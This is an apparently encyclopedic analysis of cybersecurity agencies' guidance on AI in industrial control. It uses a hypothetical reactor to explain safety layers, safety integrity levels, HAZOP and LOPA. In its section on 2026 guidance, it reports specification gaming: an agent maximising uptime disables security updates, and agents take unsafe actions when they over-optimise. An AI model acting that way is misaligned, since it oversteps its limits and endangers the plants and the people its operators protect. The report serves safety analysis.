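# Cybersecurity and functional safety in government guidance on AI in industrial control

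## Industrial control, safety layers and learned controllers

Chemical plants, water works and power networks run on operational technology (OT), the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment. For decades engineers wrote the rules that this equipment follows. Some owners now add programs that learn their behaviour from data or simulation, and most of the government advice on doing so comes from cybersecurity agencies. The main example is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* ("the joint guidance"), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued in December 2025 with eight other agencies, from seven countries in all.

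Cyber agencies deal mainly with attackers, but a trained program can also do harm without one. It may meet conditions unlike its training data, lose accuracy as the plant changes, or pick an operating temperature that is too high. Judging whether the agencies' guidance gives enough weight to these non-adversarial failures takes some knowledge of how a plant's control and protection systems work, because engineers had a discipline for such failures long before they used neural networks in plants.

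### One plant, from sensor to relief valve

The running example is an imaginary reactor with illustrative figures. Feed flows into a stirred steel vessel, where it reacts and gives off heat. Cooling water in a jacket around the vessel carries the heat away, and the contents should stay at 80 °C.

The danger is that the heat released by the reaction rises faster with temperature than the heat removed by cooling. As a rule of thumb, a reaction doubles in speed with every 10 °C rise, so this one releases about twice as much heat at 90 °C as at 80 °C, as long as unreacted feed remains. The heat removed by a given flow of water rises only in proportion to the temperature difference between the vessel and the water. With water at 20 °C, that difference grows from 60 to 70 degrees, an increase of one sixth. Opening the cooling valve further can make up the shortfall. If the reaction still releases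 heat faster than the water removes it once the valve is fully open, the result is what chemical engineers call a runaway, in which every further degree widens the gap.

In normal operation, a control loop prevents this. A sensor in the vessel sends temperature readings to a controller, which is a small industrial computer. Several times a second, the controller subtracts the setpoint, or target temperature, from the reading. If the setpoint is 80 °C and the reading is 82 °C, the difference is 2 degrees, and the controller opens the cooling valve a little further. In the simplest version, the valve opening is u₀ + K × (T − Tₛ), where T is the measured temperature, Tₛ is the setpoint, u₀ is the usual opening and K is a number that an engineer has tuned. The extra water lowers the temperature, and the cycle repeats.

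The supervisor is a program above the control loop. Every few minutes it reads the feed quality, the cooling-water temperature and the production plan, and writes a new temperature setpoint. A higher temperature speeds up the process and yields more product, so a supervisor that maximises output will tend toward the top of its temperature range.

The loop, the supervisor, the operators' screens and the ordinary alarms make up the basic process control system (BPCS). The International Electrotechnical Commission's (IEC) *Functional safety* (2016), the first part of the standard IEC 61511, defines the BPCS as the system that makes the process run as desired and performs none of the functions of the plant's separate safety system. A supervisor that writes setpoints is therefore part of the BPCS rather than the safety system, whether an engineer wrote it or training produced it.

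If the temperature still rises, other layers act one after another. The order below follows *Safety Instrumented Systems* (Lundteigen, 2026), a course text from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology that uses a pipeline under rising pressure as its example.

At 90 °C an alarm sounds and an operator can cut the feed by hand. Lundteigen points out that the operator usually relies on the control system both to see what is wrong and to act on it, so the control layer and the alarm layer are not fully independent. If the control loop and the alarm share one sensor and it reads 15 degrees low, the loop overheats the reactor and the alarm does not sound.

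The safety instrumented system (SIS) has its own temperature sensor, logic and valve on the feed line. When the reading passes 100 °C, the logic cuts power to the valve and a spring closes it. A power failure therefore also closes the valve. This specified protective action, from sensor to valve, is one safety function. The safe state depends on the plant. Switching everything off would be a mistake here, because the feed already in the vessel keeps reacting and needs cooling. Lundteigen notes that some chemical processes have to keep running until the reaction is complete for this reason.

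If the SIS also fails, the boiling contents raise the pressure until a relief valve opens. The valve is mechanical, with a spring and no electronics, so it performs a safety function without being part of the SIS. The remaining measures, such as gas detection, spill dikes and evacuation, only limit the damage.

The SIS is independent so that a fault in another system should not stop it from working. The disturbances it is meant to catch include hardware and software failures in the control system itself. Engineers call each occasion that requires the SIS to respond a demand. A learned supervisor that overheats the reactor is therefore another source of demands.

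### What a learned controller is, and where it can sit

A learned controller is a control or supervisory program whose behaviour comes from training on data or simulation, not from rules an engineer wrote. For the reactor, a developer might train a neural network on five years of plant records to reproduce the setpoints used in the best production runs. Or the developer might let a program try millions of setpoints on a simulated reactor, rewarding output and penalising overheating. Both methods produce a large set of numerical weights that turn sensor readings into a setpoint. The weights contain no explicit rule such as "never above 85 °C". *AI and Functional safety* (Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig, 2024), a presentation to automation engineers, lists this among the typical challenges of AI as "indirect implementation of specification".

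Advanced control is much older than learned controllers, and much of it also uses data. In model predictive control, a common method in process plants, an engineer writes an equation for how, for example, a reactor's temperature responds to feed and cooling, then fits a few constants from plant tests. At each step, a computer predicts the temperature for many possible sequences of moves, selects the best sequence that stays under a stated limit, applies the first move and repeats the process. This controller can also be wrong, for example if the cooling jacket fouls and the cooling constant no longer matches the plant. But the constant has a physical meaning and an engineer can check it, and the temperature limit is written explicitly in the program.

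The boundary is blurry. Some developers replace the equation with a neural network but keep the written limit, so only the prediction is learned. CISA and its partners define AI so broadly that even ladder logic (the diagram-like code of industrial controllers) and a class of safety instrumented systems count as AI that does not use machine learning. Their advice is mainly about machine learning, language models and AI agents.

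A learned controller's place in the control system matters at least as much as how it works. In the most limited role, it only makes recommendations. For example, the screen shows a recommended setpoint of 84 °C, and an operator decides whether to enter it. Most of the plant-floor uses that CISA lists are roughly of this kind, with models that flag equipment trouble or predict maintenance needs.

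If the same program writes the setpoint directly, its output no longer passes through the operator. The ordinary loop still moves the valve, but it will hold the temperature at the setpoint even when the setpoint is wrong. A developer can also replace the loop with the network, which then moves the cooling valve directly, so a bad output reaches the process within seconds.

The last place a trained model could go is inside the safety instrumented system (SIS), where it would determine whether to shut the feed. Myklebust and colleagues expect this only in rare cases and say it would require steps, such as data preparation and retraining decisions, that existing functional-safety standards do not cover.

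In the joint guidance, CISA lists "maintaining a known safe state" among the uses of small trained models in local controllers. Read literally, that is the job for which IEC specifies an SIS. The agencies may mean only keeping the process within its normal range, but an owner who took the phrase literally could put a safety function into the control layer without noticing.

### Functional safety and its two kinds of failure

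Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on control and protection systems working correctly. Dikes, thick vessel walls and evacuation drills also make the reactor safer, but they are part of safety in general. In the companion chapter *Functional Safety*, Lundteigen (2026) finds the official definitions vague and narrows the term to "the safety achieved by active safety systems in response to hazardous situations". Under that definition, the learned supervisor is outside functional safety and enters the analysis only through the demands it places on those systems. By contrast, CISA treats functional safety in the joint guidance as the formal name for physical safety in general.

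Engineers in this field classify failures by cause. *Failures and Failure Classification*, by Lundteigen and Rausand, quotes the IEC definition of a random hardware failure as one that occurs at a random time and results from degradation of the hardware. For example, the stem of the reactor's feed valve may corrode until it sticks. Nobody can predict when that will happen, but an engineer with records from enough valves can estimate the failure rate.

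A systematic failure results from a fault that someone introduced in the specification, the design or a later change. The entry *systematic failure* (2014) in Electropedia, the IEC's online vocabulary, describes it as "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause", which only a change to the design, the procedures or something similar can remove. Suppose an engineer used wrong data to set the reactor's trip at 100 °C, when the true point of no return is 95 °C. The trip would come too late every time, even with every part working perfectly. A second identical SIS would not help, because it would have the same wrong setting.

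That difference decides what goes into the reliability figures. The measure for a safety function that seldom has to act is its probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that it fails when the plant needs it. IEC sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SIL). For functions with less than one demand a year, Lundteigen gives these bands:

| Level | PFD | Roughly |
|---|---|---|
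| SIL 1 | at least 0.01, below 0.1 | one failure in 10 to 100 demands |
| SIL 2 | at least 0.001, below 0.01 | one in 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | at least 0.0001, below 0.001 | one in 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | at least 0.00001, below 0.0001 | one in 10,000 to 100,000 |

A function with a PFD of 0.005 falls in SIL 2 and fails about once in 200 demands. A SIL applies to a single function, such as closing the reactor's feed valve at 100 °C, not to the whole SIS. Process plants mostly need only SIL 1 and 2 because they have several layers of protection that each reduce the risk. Railway signalling often needs SIL 4 because few other safeguards could prevent an accident if it failed.

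The bands apply only while demands are rare. If a learned supervisor caused the reactor to trip every month, the function would no longer count as low-demand, and engineers would have to judge it by its dangerous failures per hour instead.

The PFD also counts only random failures. According to *Random versus Systematic Failures*, by exida, a company that certifies safety equipment, the committee behind the standards decided to leave systematic failures out of the probability calculation. Engineers deal with systematic faults through reviews, tests, competent staff and controlled changes, and the standards require more of these measures as the SIL rises.

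Learned controllers fall almost entirely into that gap. Weights do not wear out, so a network with fixed weights that turns a certain combination of readings into a setpoint of 95 °C will normally do so again whenever that combination returns. How often this happens depends on how often the plant enters that condition, which tables of component failure rates do not show. Some programs add randomness to their outputs, which makes the pattern less regular, but the cause still lies in the training, and more reliable hardware will not remove it.

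### Two standards, one for makers and one for users

Before the 1980s, the logic of safety systems consisted of relays. When programmable controllers arrived, many engineers doubted that they belonged in safety systems. Lundteigen lists their reasons: software was less transparent than wiring and harder to verify, its faults could stay hidden until a particular operating condition triggered them, and people could easily change it and break something. People now raise much the same objections to neural networks.

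Safety engineers once distrusted programmable systems, and the industry responded in 1998 with IEC 61508, a general standard for electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems in any sector. This is a precedent for accepting learned controllers, but it applies only in part. A reviewer can compare a programmer's control logic with the specification it was written from, but nobody can do this with a learned controller's weights.

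IEC 61511 is the version of IEC 61508 for the process industries. The company that makes the reactor's safety controller follows IEC 61508, usually with a certificate from an outside body. The plant owner and the engineering firm follow IEC 61511 when they choose the trip temperature, assemble certified parts into an SIS, test it and later modify it. IEC lists chemicals, oil and gas, paper, pharmaceuticals, food and non-nuclear power generation as examples of process industries, but does not list water works or electricity networks.

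An owner who programs the safety instrumented system in one of the restricted languages of industrial controllers stays within IEC 61511, but anyone who writes safety code in a general-purpose language must follow the software part of IEC 61508. Myklebust and colleagues leave open how to divide coverage of a trained model between the two standards. The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010. The draft vocabulary for the next edition, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), adds definitions for artificial intelligence as a class of software technology.

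### Where each discipline starts

Suppose the reactor's setpoint is 95 °C one night. A security engineer wants to know who could have set it and how, such as through a stolen password, a vendor's remote connection or tampered training data. CISA advises security teams to use ATT&CK and its AI counterpart ATLAS, two catalogues of attackers' techniques from the US non-profit MITRE.

A functional-safety engineer starts with the reactor and its hazards. Lundteigen takes the opening questions from a 1981 paper by Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick: what could go wrong, how often does it happen, and what are the consequences? The engineer lists "setpoint too high" because it leads to a runaway, whether the cause is a tired operator, a software bug or a neural network, and then estimates how often it would happen.

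Functional safety and cybersecurity each miss some hazards. Safety-layer calculations assume that safeguards fail independently, but an intruder has no failure rate and can raise the setpoint and silence the alarm in the same minute. The IEC acknowledged part of this problem in 2016, when it added a security risk assessment to IEC 61511. Cybersecurity controls, in turn, don't stop a learned supervisor that sets the reactor to 95 °C without any intruder involved. Its login is valid, its message is authentic and the network traffic looks normal. Access control and encryption work as designed, and the reactor heats up until a setpoint limit, an operator or the SIS stops it.

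## What the cyber agencies' guidance says about failures without an attacker

In their joint guidance, CISA and its partners write more about failures without an attacker, such as a learned supervisor setting the reactor to 95 °C, than the word "secure" in the title suggests. They describe most of the ways a trained program can go wrong by itself, but offer much less on how to find those failures in a particular plant or how dependable the safeguards should be.

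### Authors, contributors and legal force

CISA's main co-author was the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC). The other seven co-authors were the AI Security Center of the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), and the national cybersecurity agencies of Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. None of the nine agencies regulates the safety of industrial plants. NSA (2025) released the text as a "Cybersecurity Information Sheet" but described its subject as new risks to both the safety and the security of OT.

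In the acknowledgements, CISA thanks the oil company BP, the network-equipment maker Cisco, four security firms (Darktrace, Fortinet, Nozomi Networks and Palo Alto Networks) and some unnamed Australian critical infrastructure organisations. BP runs refineries, so it employs people who work with safety instrumented systems, and the Australian organisations may too. The agencies could probably have drawn on their knowledge, but CISA does not say what each contributor supplied. The list includes no safety regulator, standards committee or certifier of safety equipment.

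The document has no legal force. According to its disclaimer, all action under it is voluntary and it overrides no existing legal duty.

### Safety in the definitions and the risk table

In the introduction, the agencies give process models that drift over time and bypasses of safety processes as two examples of significant risk. Drift can happen without an attacker, and a bypass can happen with or without one. The agencies then define "safety" as functional safety when the word is used alone, and mention dams, wastewater treatment and automated vehicle traffic as systems that can hurt people.

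In the appendix, CISA takes its definition of functional safety from IEC 61508, by way of a 2022 IEC slide presentation. It adds a wider definition from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), under which safety means freedom from conditions that can cause death, injury, or damage to property or the environment. The NIST definition covers an overheated vessel whatever the cause, so it clearly covers overheating caused by bad output from a learned supervisor. CISA's definition of AI risk is equally broad and does not mention attackers. It combines the chance that adding AI leads to an event that harms the safety, security or function of infrastructure with how bad that event would be.

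The agencies' table of known AI risks is the best evidence that they took failures without an attacker seriously. It has ten rows, and CISA says the list is not exhaustive.

| Risk, as CISA labels it | What can go wrong | Safety among the listed impacts? |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity risks | Someone manipulates the data, model or software | Yes |
| Data quality | Poor sensor data produces a poor model | Yes |
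| AI model drift | Accuracy falls as the data or the process changes | Yes |
| Lack of explainability | Staff cannot diagnose or correct an error | Yes |
| Operator cognitive load and unnecessary downtime | False alarms distract operators | Yes |
| Regulatory compliance | The owner cannot produce a required audit trail | Yes |
| AI dependency | Operators miss what the AI misses and lose manual skills | No |
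| Interoperability issues | The AI and older equipment use different data formats | No |
| Complexity | Extra automation makes the whole system more complicated | Yes |
| Reliability | The AI decides wrongly or invents information | Yes |

Only one of the ten rows in CISA's risk table is labelled "cybersecurity". The other nine describe problems that can occur without an attacker, except for a warning in the data quality row that attackers could exploit a central store of plant data. Eight rows list harm to safety as a possible result. The AI dependency row does not, which is odd because the risk CISA describes there is that operators miss safety-critical information.

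An unsafe setpoint would come under reliability, where CISA warns that AI may not be dependable enough to make critical decisions alone. Drift has its own row in the table, but extrapolation does not. CISA includes extrapolation under drift, which it attributes to data that the initial training data did not represent. But a model can encounter unfamiliar conditions on its first day of service, before anything in the plant has changed. If the reactor's training records contain no summer with cooling water above 25 °C, the model will have to extrapolate the first time the water gets warmer than that.

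The reliability row also contains the strongest sentence in the document: AI such as large language models (LLMs) "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT environments. This is blunt for voluntary advice from cyber agencies, but it is hard to apply because its scope is unclear. CISA's reason is that such models invent plausible falsehoods, which suggests that it had chatbots and similar systems in mind. However, "such as" leaves open whether the advice also covers a small neural network trained on reactor records.

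"Safety decisions" is just as unclear. Shutting the feed valve at 100 °C is obviously one. Raising the setpoint from 80 to 84 °C is a production decision that also affects safety, and a learned supervisor makes decisions like it every few minutes. The sentence keeps language models out of the SIS but doesn't restrict the supervisor if the phrase covers only the first kind of decision, and it rules out nearly any use of a language model to control a hazardous process if the phrase covers both. CISA does not define the phrase, and the sentence appears only in that table cell, not in the later recommendations.

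### What the agencies give readers to work with

For each risk, CISA names the sections that contain the remedies. For poor data quality, it names only section 2.2, "Manage OT Data Security Risks for AI Systems". Most of that section is about data security, including who can see, store or alter the data and which foreign governments could demand it. In the single item on quality, the agencies acknowledge that data on safety-related edge cases is valuable but difficult to capture, and recommend using operators' expertise and a data integrity programme. They don't explain how an owner can judge whether there are enough records of such cases, such as a reactor nearly overheating.

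The development process in section 1.2 comes from earlier guidelines by CISA and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. Its four stages are secure design, secure procurement or development, secure deployment, and secure operation and maintenance. In one clause within these stages, the agencies tell owners to verify that the AI works as intended. They do not ask anyone at any stage to list the plant's hazards or decide what the AI must never do, the two tasks a functional-safety engineer would start with.

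In section 3.4, the agencies say that current international AI standards mostly suit office IT rather than OT, and that AI systems may fail to meet the rigorous safety standards of critical infrastructure. They do not name those safety standards, but they list three documents from the "Securing Artificial Intelligence" committee of the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI). One is a guide to cybersecurity for AI models, another sets baseline cybersecurity requirements, and the third covers the security of the data supply chain, so an owner could comply with all three and still run a supervisor that overheats the reactor.

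The only worked business case has a similar gap. A fictional company wants a model that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead, and hopes to cut downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%. Under "Risk", CISA lists only that the company might replace equipment too early if the model performs badly. CISA omits the opposite error, in which the model rates a failing generator as healthy, the crew postpones an inspection, and the generator breaks down in service.

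The company's list of requirements includes reliable detection, so missed failures were presumably considered, at least as a matter of performance. But the safety and security requirements are about protecting the data, limiting network load and keeping false alarms rare, and none sets a limit on missed failures. That may be tolerable for a system that advises on maintenance, because people still inspect the generator. If the example were used as a template for a program that writes setpoints, it would leave out the hazard.

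The guidance barely mentions the tools of functional safety. It cites IEC 61508 only as the source of a definition, and it does not mention IEC 61511, safety integrity levels, or the two standard methods of hazard analysis in process plants, the hazard and operability study (HAZOP) and layer of protection analysis (LOPA). In a HAZOP, a team asks what would follow if each flow, temperature or pressure went too high or too low. LOPA multiplies the frequency of an initiating failure by the PFD of each independent safeguard. None of the sixteen entries in the list of further resources is a functional-safety document. The closest is NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a method for managing risks from AI in any field.

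Some of the practical advice would still help the reactor's owner. In section 2.1 the agencies tell owners to check whether an established technology would do the job before they buy AI. In section 1.3 they suggest training operators to check AI outputs against other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor, a voltage reading or their own senses, and to know what to do when the outputs are wrong. Section 2.3 includes a contract term under which AI vendors should disclose not only security vulnerabilities but also any sign that the product can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. A vendor that learned its supervisor had overheated another customer's reactor would have to disclose it under that term.

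### The recommendations sorted by cause

Most of the practical measures are in sections 2.4, 3.2, 3.3, 4.1 and 4.2, which cover integration, security frameworks, testing, monitoring and failsafe mechanisms. Sorting them shows how much of the advice an owner could use when no attacker is involved. The classification is this reference's own, not the agencies'.

Each paragraph or bullet point that tells somebody to do something counts as one recommendation, however many instructions it contains. Lists of challenges and benefits do not count, nor does the worked monitoring example in section 4.1. A recommendation falls under "attack" if it mentions attackers, security or a security measure and no other kind of problem. It falls under "non-adversarial failure" if it mentions safety, or a problem such as inaccuracy, poor performance or delay, and nothing about security. It falls under "both" if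 it mentions both kinds of problem, or if it mentions neither and would apply whatever the cause.

| Section | Attack | Non-adversarial failure | Both | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 Integration | 5 | 2 | 6 | 13 |
| 3.2 Security frameworks | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 3.3 Testing | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 4.1 Monitoring and oversight | 1 | 4 | 3 | 8 |
| 4.2 Failsafe mechanisms | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 13 | 8 | 12 | 33 |

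Twenty of the 33 recommendations therefore apply to failures without an attacker, and eight are mainly about them. In section 2.4, for example, CISA advises owners to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a human is in the loop, citing safety and delay. In section 4.1, it tells them to learn in which states the AI produces wrong results and how many false alarms it raises compared with the number of real events it detects.

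Of the 12 recommendations in the "both" column, six mention attacks and failures without an attacker together, such as the advice to set operating bounds that reveal drift, harmful changes to the model or security risks. The other six, such as the advice to keep a way to return to conventional automation or manual control, don't specify a cause.

One debatable case is the request in section 4.2 that owners add AI failure states to their "functional safety and incident response processes". That paragraph counts as both here because incident response is mainly a security practice, but another reader might move it to non-adversarial failure. Adding the five measures in the monitoring example would change little, since two are about attacks, two are about performance and one is general. The totals would become 15, 10 and 13.

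CISA refers readers to section 3.2 for the reliability risk, which covers wrong decisions by the AI itself, but all six recommendations in that section are about attacks. Only one of the 11 recommendations in sections 4.1 and 4.2 is about attacks alone, so these sections, at the end of the document, are a better starting point for an owner worried about the supervisor's own mistakes.

The document's precise sentences are mostly about security, which a count of sentences doesn't show. For attacks, CISA tells readers which catalogues of attack techniques to use, which logs to collect and which way data should flow out of the plant. For non-adversarial failures, it tells them to establish "thresholds for safe behavior". The reactor's threshold could be 85, 90 or 95 °C, depending on how much cooling remains at each temperature, but CISA gives no method for choosing it. Its most specific technique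 for detecting a model's own errors is statistical process control, which flags values outside their normal spread, and it appears only in the example about predicting maintenance downtime.

The agencies have a reasonable defence for not setting out detailed safety methods. In section 4.2 they tell owners to include the AI's failure states, and ways to bypass or replace the AI, in their existing functional safety processes, and they note that every sector has its own safety states and procedures. A chemical company that works to IEC 61511 would then review the learned supervisor with far more detailed methods than the nine cyber agencies could fit into 25 pages. Repeating those methods in the guidance might only introduce errors.

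This works for owners who have such a process. But the guidance is for critical infrastructure in general, including small water utilities that may have neither a functional-safety engineer nor an IEC 61511 programme. These utilities are also the readers most likely to treat the document as complete. The guidance could have named the two standards and one method of hazard analysis in a few lines, about as much space as the three ETSI titles take up.

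### Homeland Security's guidelines of April 2024

In April 2024, CISA's parent, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS), had already issued broader guidelines, called "Mitigating AI Risk", for the owners of infrastructure in all 16 sectors that the US government considers critical. CISA led the work. Industrial Cyber's *US DHS delivers safety and security guidelines to secure critical infrastructure* reports that the guidelines divide AI risk into attacks that use AI, attacks on AI systems, and failures in AI design and implementation. The last category covers defects in how people plan, build or run an AI tool that make it malfunction and disrupt operations.

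*DHS issues AI security and safety guidelines for critical infrastructure*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, lists problems that can fall under this last heading: inconsistent maintenance, too much or too little reliance on the AI, statistical bias, supply chain vulnerabilities and brittleness. A brittle system works well until conditions change and then fails badly, as a learned supervisor could in an unusually hot week. Supply chain vulnerabilities fit the heading less well, because attackers often exploit them.

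DHS based the categories on assessments that the federal agencies responsible for each sector completed in January 2024. According to Industrial Cyber, those agencies identified more than 150 beneficial uses of AI. The most common involved prediction, and companies had mainly used AI for work that was already partly automated. Adoption was lower for optimisation, forecasting and simulation. The agencies therefore had less experience to draw on when assessing optimisation programs, such as one that searches for the most productive reactor temperature and can choose an unsafe setpoint.

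DHS organised its advice around the four functions in NIST's framework (govern, map, measure and manage) rather than the same three headings. It advises owners to build a culture of risk management, understand where and how they use AI, find repeatable ways to measure its risks, and act on the most important ones. Some of the language still comes from cybersecurity. Under "govern", DHS tells companies to organise themselves so that security is a top business priority.

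The sector agencies had reported the measures that best suit design failures: validating datasets and models, having people oversee automated processes, and setting policies for AI use. Neither Industrial Cyber nor Hogan Lovells reports separate measures for design failures or any engineering method for finding them. DHS featured these failures prominently in its scheme, but an engineer probably could not have done much more with the 2024 advice than with the joint guidance.

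The US Department of Energy also listed "unintentional failure modes" among four broad kinds of AI risk the same year, as Dark Reading's *Feds* reported. The magazine itself judged that failures in design and implementation were far more likely than attacks to cause trouble. Later in 2024, DHS published a framework that divided responsibilities between AI developers, infrastructure owners and others. Security Today's *DHS Releases Framework for Safe, Secure Deployment of AI in Critical Infrastructure* (2024) reports that DHS urged developers to test for biases and failure modes as well as vulnerabilities, and to support independent assessments of models that pose heightened risks to infrastructure.

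The joint guidance of December 2025 covers non-adversarial failure in more detail than the 2024 scheme but gives it less prominence. Most of the nine table rows outside cybersecurity would have fitted under the 2024 heading of design and implementation failures, and some, such as alarm load, are much closer to the daily work of a control room. But the joint guidance has no separate category for failure without an attacker, which the 2024 scheme listed as one of three things to plan for. Readers have to piece the subject together from the table and several sections, most of which also discuss security.

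### Guidance since December 2025

The agencies do not seem to have revised the joint guidance by December 2026. CISA's version history has one entry, the initial version of 3 December 2025. In mid-2026, ASD's ACSC still listed the document with the date 4 December 2025 on its publications list, which it sorts by date of update.

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC, 2026) is the most relevant later text. It covers AI agents, which are programs that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision, usually using a language model. Six agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States wrote it, mainly for IT environments, and CISA (2026) announced it on 1 May 2026. It refers readers back to the December 2025 principles for guidance on governing AI in OT.

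The agencies go further than the joint guidance did on unintended behaviour, though. They describe specification gaming, in which a program meets its stated goal in a way its designers did not want. Their example is an agent that has to maximise a system's uptime, so it disables security updates to avoid restarts. They also warn that an agent can take extreme or unsafe actions when it optimises too hard and nobody has enforced clear boundaries. A supervisor that earns reward for output and pushes the reactor toward its upper temperature limit has the same problem, although ASD's ACSC does not discuss process control.

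The guidance therefore advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad access to critical systems. Agents should stop and call for a person when uncertain. Tests should include situations beyond normal training conditions, and people should approve actions that are high-impact or hard to reverse. An owner who applied these rules would not let an AI agent write the reactor's setpoints.

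Near the end, the six agencies recommend a safety engineering method, which the nine had not done in December. The method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), comes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Analysts draw a system as a set of control loops and ask, for each command, when it would be dangerous to give it, withhold it or mistime it. On the reactor, "raise the setpoint" is dangerous whenever the cooling valve is already almost fully open. That holds whether a thief or a neural network issues the command, so one analysis can serve both security and safety. The agencies recommend STPA for this joint use, along with a related method for investigating incidents.

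The recommendation has less force because it appears in a chapter on future risks, for security practitioners and researchers, rather than in the chapters on deploying and operating agents. Earlier in the document, ASD's ACSC and its partners argue that AI systems are fundamentally IT systems, and that organisations should manage their security within existing cybersecurity frameworks. That makes sense for stolen credentials, but a plant that followed it literally might leave the hazard analysis to a security team that has never done one.

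Other publications from these agencies in 2026 were about attacks. In June the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) issued a joint statement on the most advanced AI models, which NCSC NZ's *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action* presents as a response to changing cyber risk. In August CISA, the FBI and other agencies warned that attackers were using AI to write scripts that break into Siemens S7 controllers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs* (2026). Such controllers run loops like the reactor's, and the warning covered water, energy, food and manufacturing. Cyber agencies understandably focus on attacks when attackers are already using AI against such equipment.

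NIST, which is not one of the nine authors, has started work that may fill part of the gap. *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) sets out plans for a version of NIST's AI framework for critical infrastructure, including industrial control systems. Sheh and Stanley intend it to cover predictable behaviour, fail-safe operation and graceful degradation, in which a system loses performance gradually instead of failing all at once. One of their examples is a plant-monitoring system that watches for conditions outside its "verified regions of validity". Operating in those conditions is extrapolation, the failure with no row in CISA's table. The document, dated April 2026, is a two-page concept note, in which Sheh and Stanley were still asking operators for use cases and for gaps in the existing guidance.

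## How hazard analysis counts the risk from a failing controller

Process engineers treat a badly chosen setpoint as another event that can start an accident. They estimate how often it will happen and how often each safeguard will fail to stop it. The joint guidance leaves these methods out, but engineers use them throughout the life of a plant that follows IEC 61511. The methods can also cover a learned controller if someone can estimate how often it will fail, but that estimate is hard to make.

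### The life cycle in IEC 61511

IEC's 2020 technical report on the 2016 edition first covers management and verification, then follows the stages in the order a plant goes through them, starting with the hazard study. Ed Marszal, president of the safety consultancy Kenexis and a contributor to the US committee on the standard since 1994, says in a podcast that the study team must describe each hazardous event, its causes, likelihood and consequences, and the extra risk reduction the plant needs. The team must also cover start-up, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal running, and record its assumptions.

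The team then divides the risk reduction among the safeguards, which on the reactor are the relief valve and the safety function that closes the feed valve at 100 °C. The safety function's share determines its target probability of failure on demand (PFD).

Next, engineers write the safety requirements specification, which sets out the sensor, the trip temperature, the valve, the response time and the tests. Derbyshire (2016), in *The long awaited IEC 61511 edition 2 and what it means*, welcomes the new edition's requirement that this document be clear and precise. He describes a technician who has to get through 25 pages of project history to find the data for a test. The response time depends on the process safety time, which Primatech's *Changes in the Second Edition of IEC 61511* (2017) defines as the time from a failure in the process or its control system to the hazardous event if the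 safety function does not operate.

In the design stage, engineers choose the parts and calculate whether they reach the target PFD. They then validate the installed system by testing it against the specification before the plant starts. During operation, technicians run proof tests at fixed intervals to find hidden faults, such as a feed valve stuck open. The 2016 edition also requires owners to record how often demands occur and to check the hazard study's assumptions, although Derbyshire points out that it doesn't specify how often they should do so.

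Modification is the last stage before decommissioning. Primatech gives redesigning the basic process control system as an example of a modification that can change what the safety instrumented system has to do. Adding a learned supervisor is such a redesign, so the owner must return to the hazard study.

### Four lines of a HAZOP

A HAZOP team works through the plant one part at a time. Some lines for the reactor might look like this:

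| Deviation | Cause | Consequence | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| More temperature | In a hot week, the learned supervisor writes a setpoint of 95 °C | Runaway, possible rupture | Alarm at 90 °C, trip at 100 °C, relief valve |
| More temperature | The cooling-water sensor reads 8 degrees low, so the supervisor overestimates the cooling and raises the setpoint | The same, with less cooling in reserve | The same |
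| Less temperature | After a false feed-quality reading, the supervisor writes 60 °C | Unreacted feed builds up and reacts all at once when the vessel warms | None until 90 °C |
| Temperature changes too often | The supervisor alternates between 78 and 86 °C | The cooling valve wears and starts to stick | Routine inspection |

The third line is easy to miss if you think of the hazard as the AI overheating the reactor, because a low setpoint looks safe and would trigger no alarm while the feed accumulates.

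In a hazard analysis, the team can list only the wrong outputs it thinks of. Nobody can determine from a network's weights which setpoints it might produce, so it is sensible to assume that the supervisor can write any setpoint the control system will accept, and to work out the consequences of the worst one.

### Working out the reactor's LOPA

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) shows that a runaway is possible, but not whether the safeguards are good enough. Layer of protection analysis (LOPA) is used to assess the safeguards by multiplying the initiating event's frequency by their probabilities of failure on demand. Two of the method's originators describe its result as an order-of-magnitude approximation. *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026) adds that LOPA was meant for the 1 to 5% of scenarios that confuse a HAZOP team, and that experienced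 people can judge the rest without it. A learned supervisor is a good candidate for LOPA because few teams have experience with one.

Suppose that control failures drive the reactor toward a runaway 0.1 times a year. The relief valve has a PFD of 0.01 and the safety function a PFD of 0.005. The company tolerates 10⁻⁵ ruptures a year, or one in 100,000 years. Some countries set such numerical limits, but according to Marszal the United States leaves the choice to companies. The second column below shows the case where a learned supervisor raises the total number of dangerous excursions to 0.5 a year.

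| | Conventional control | Learned supervisor | Learned supervisor, better safety function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous excursions a year | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| PFD of relief valve | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| PFD of safety function | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.002 |
| Ruptures a year | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁵ |
| One rupture in | 200,000 years | 40,000 years | 100,000 years |

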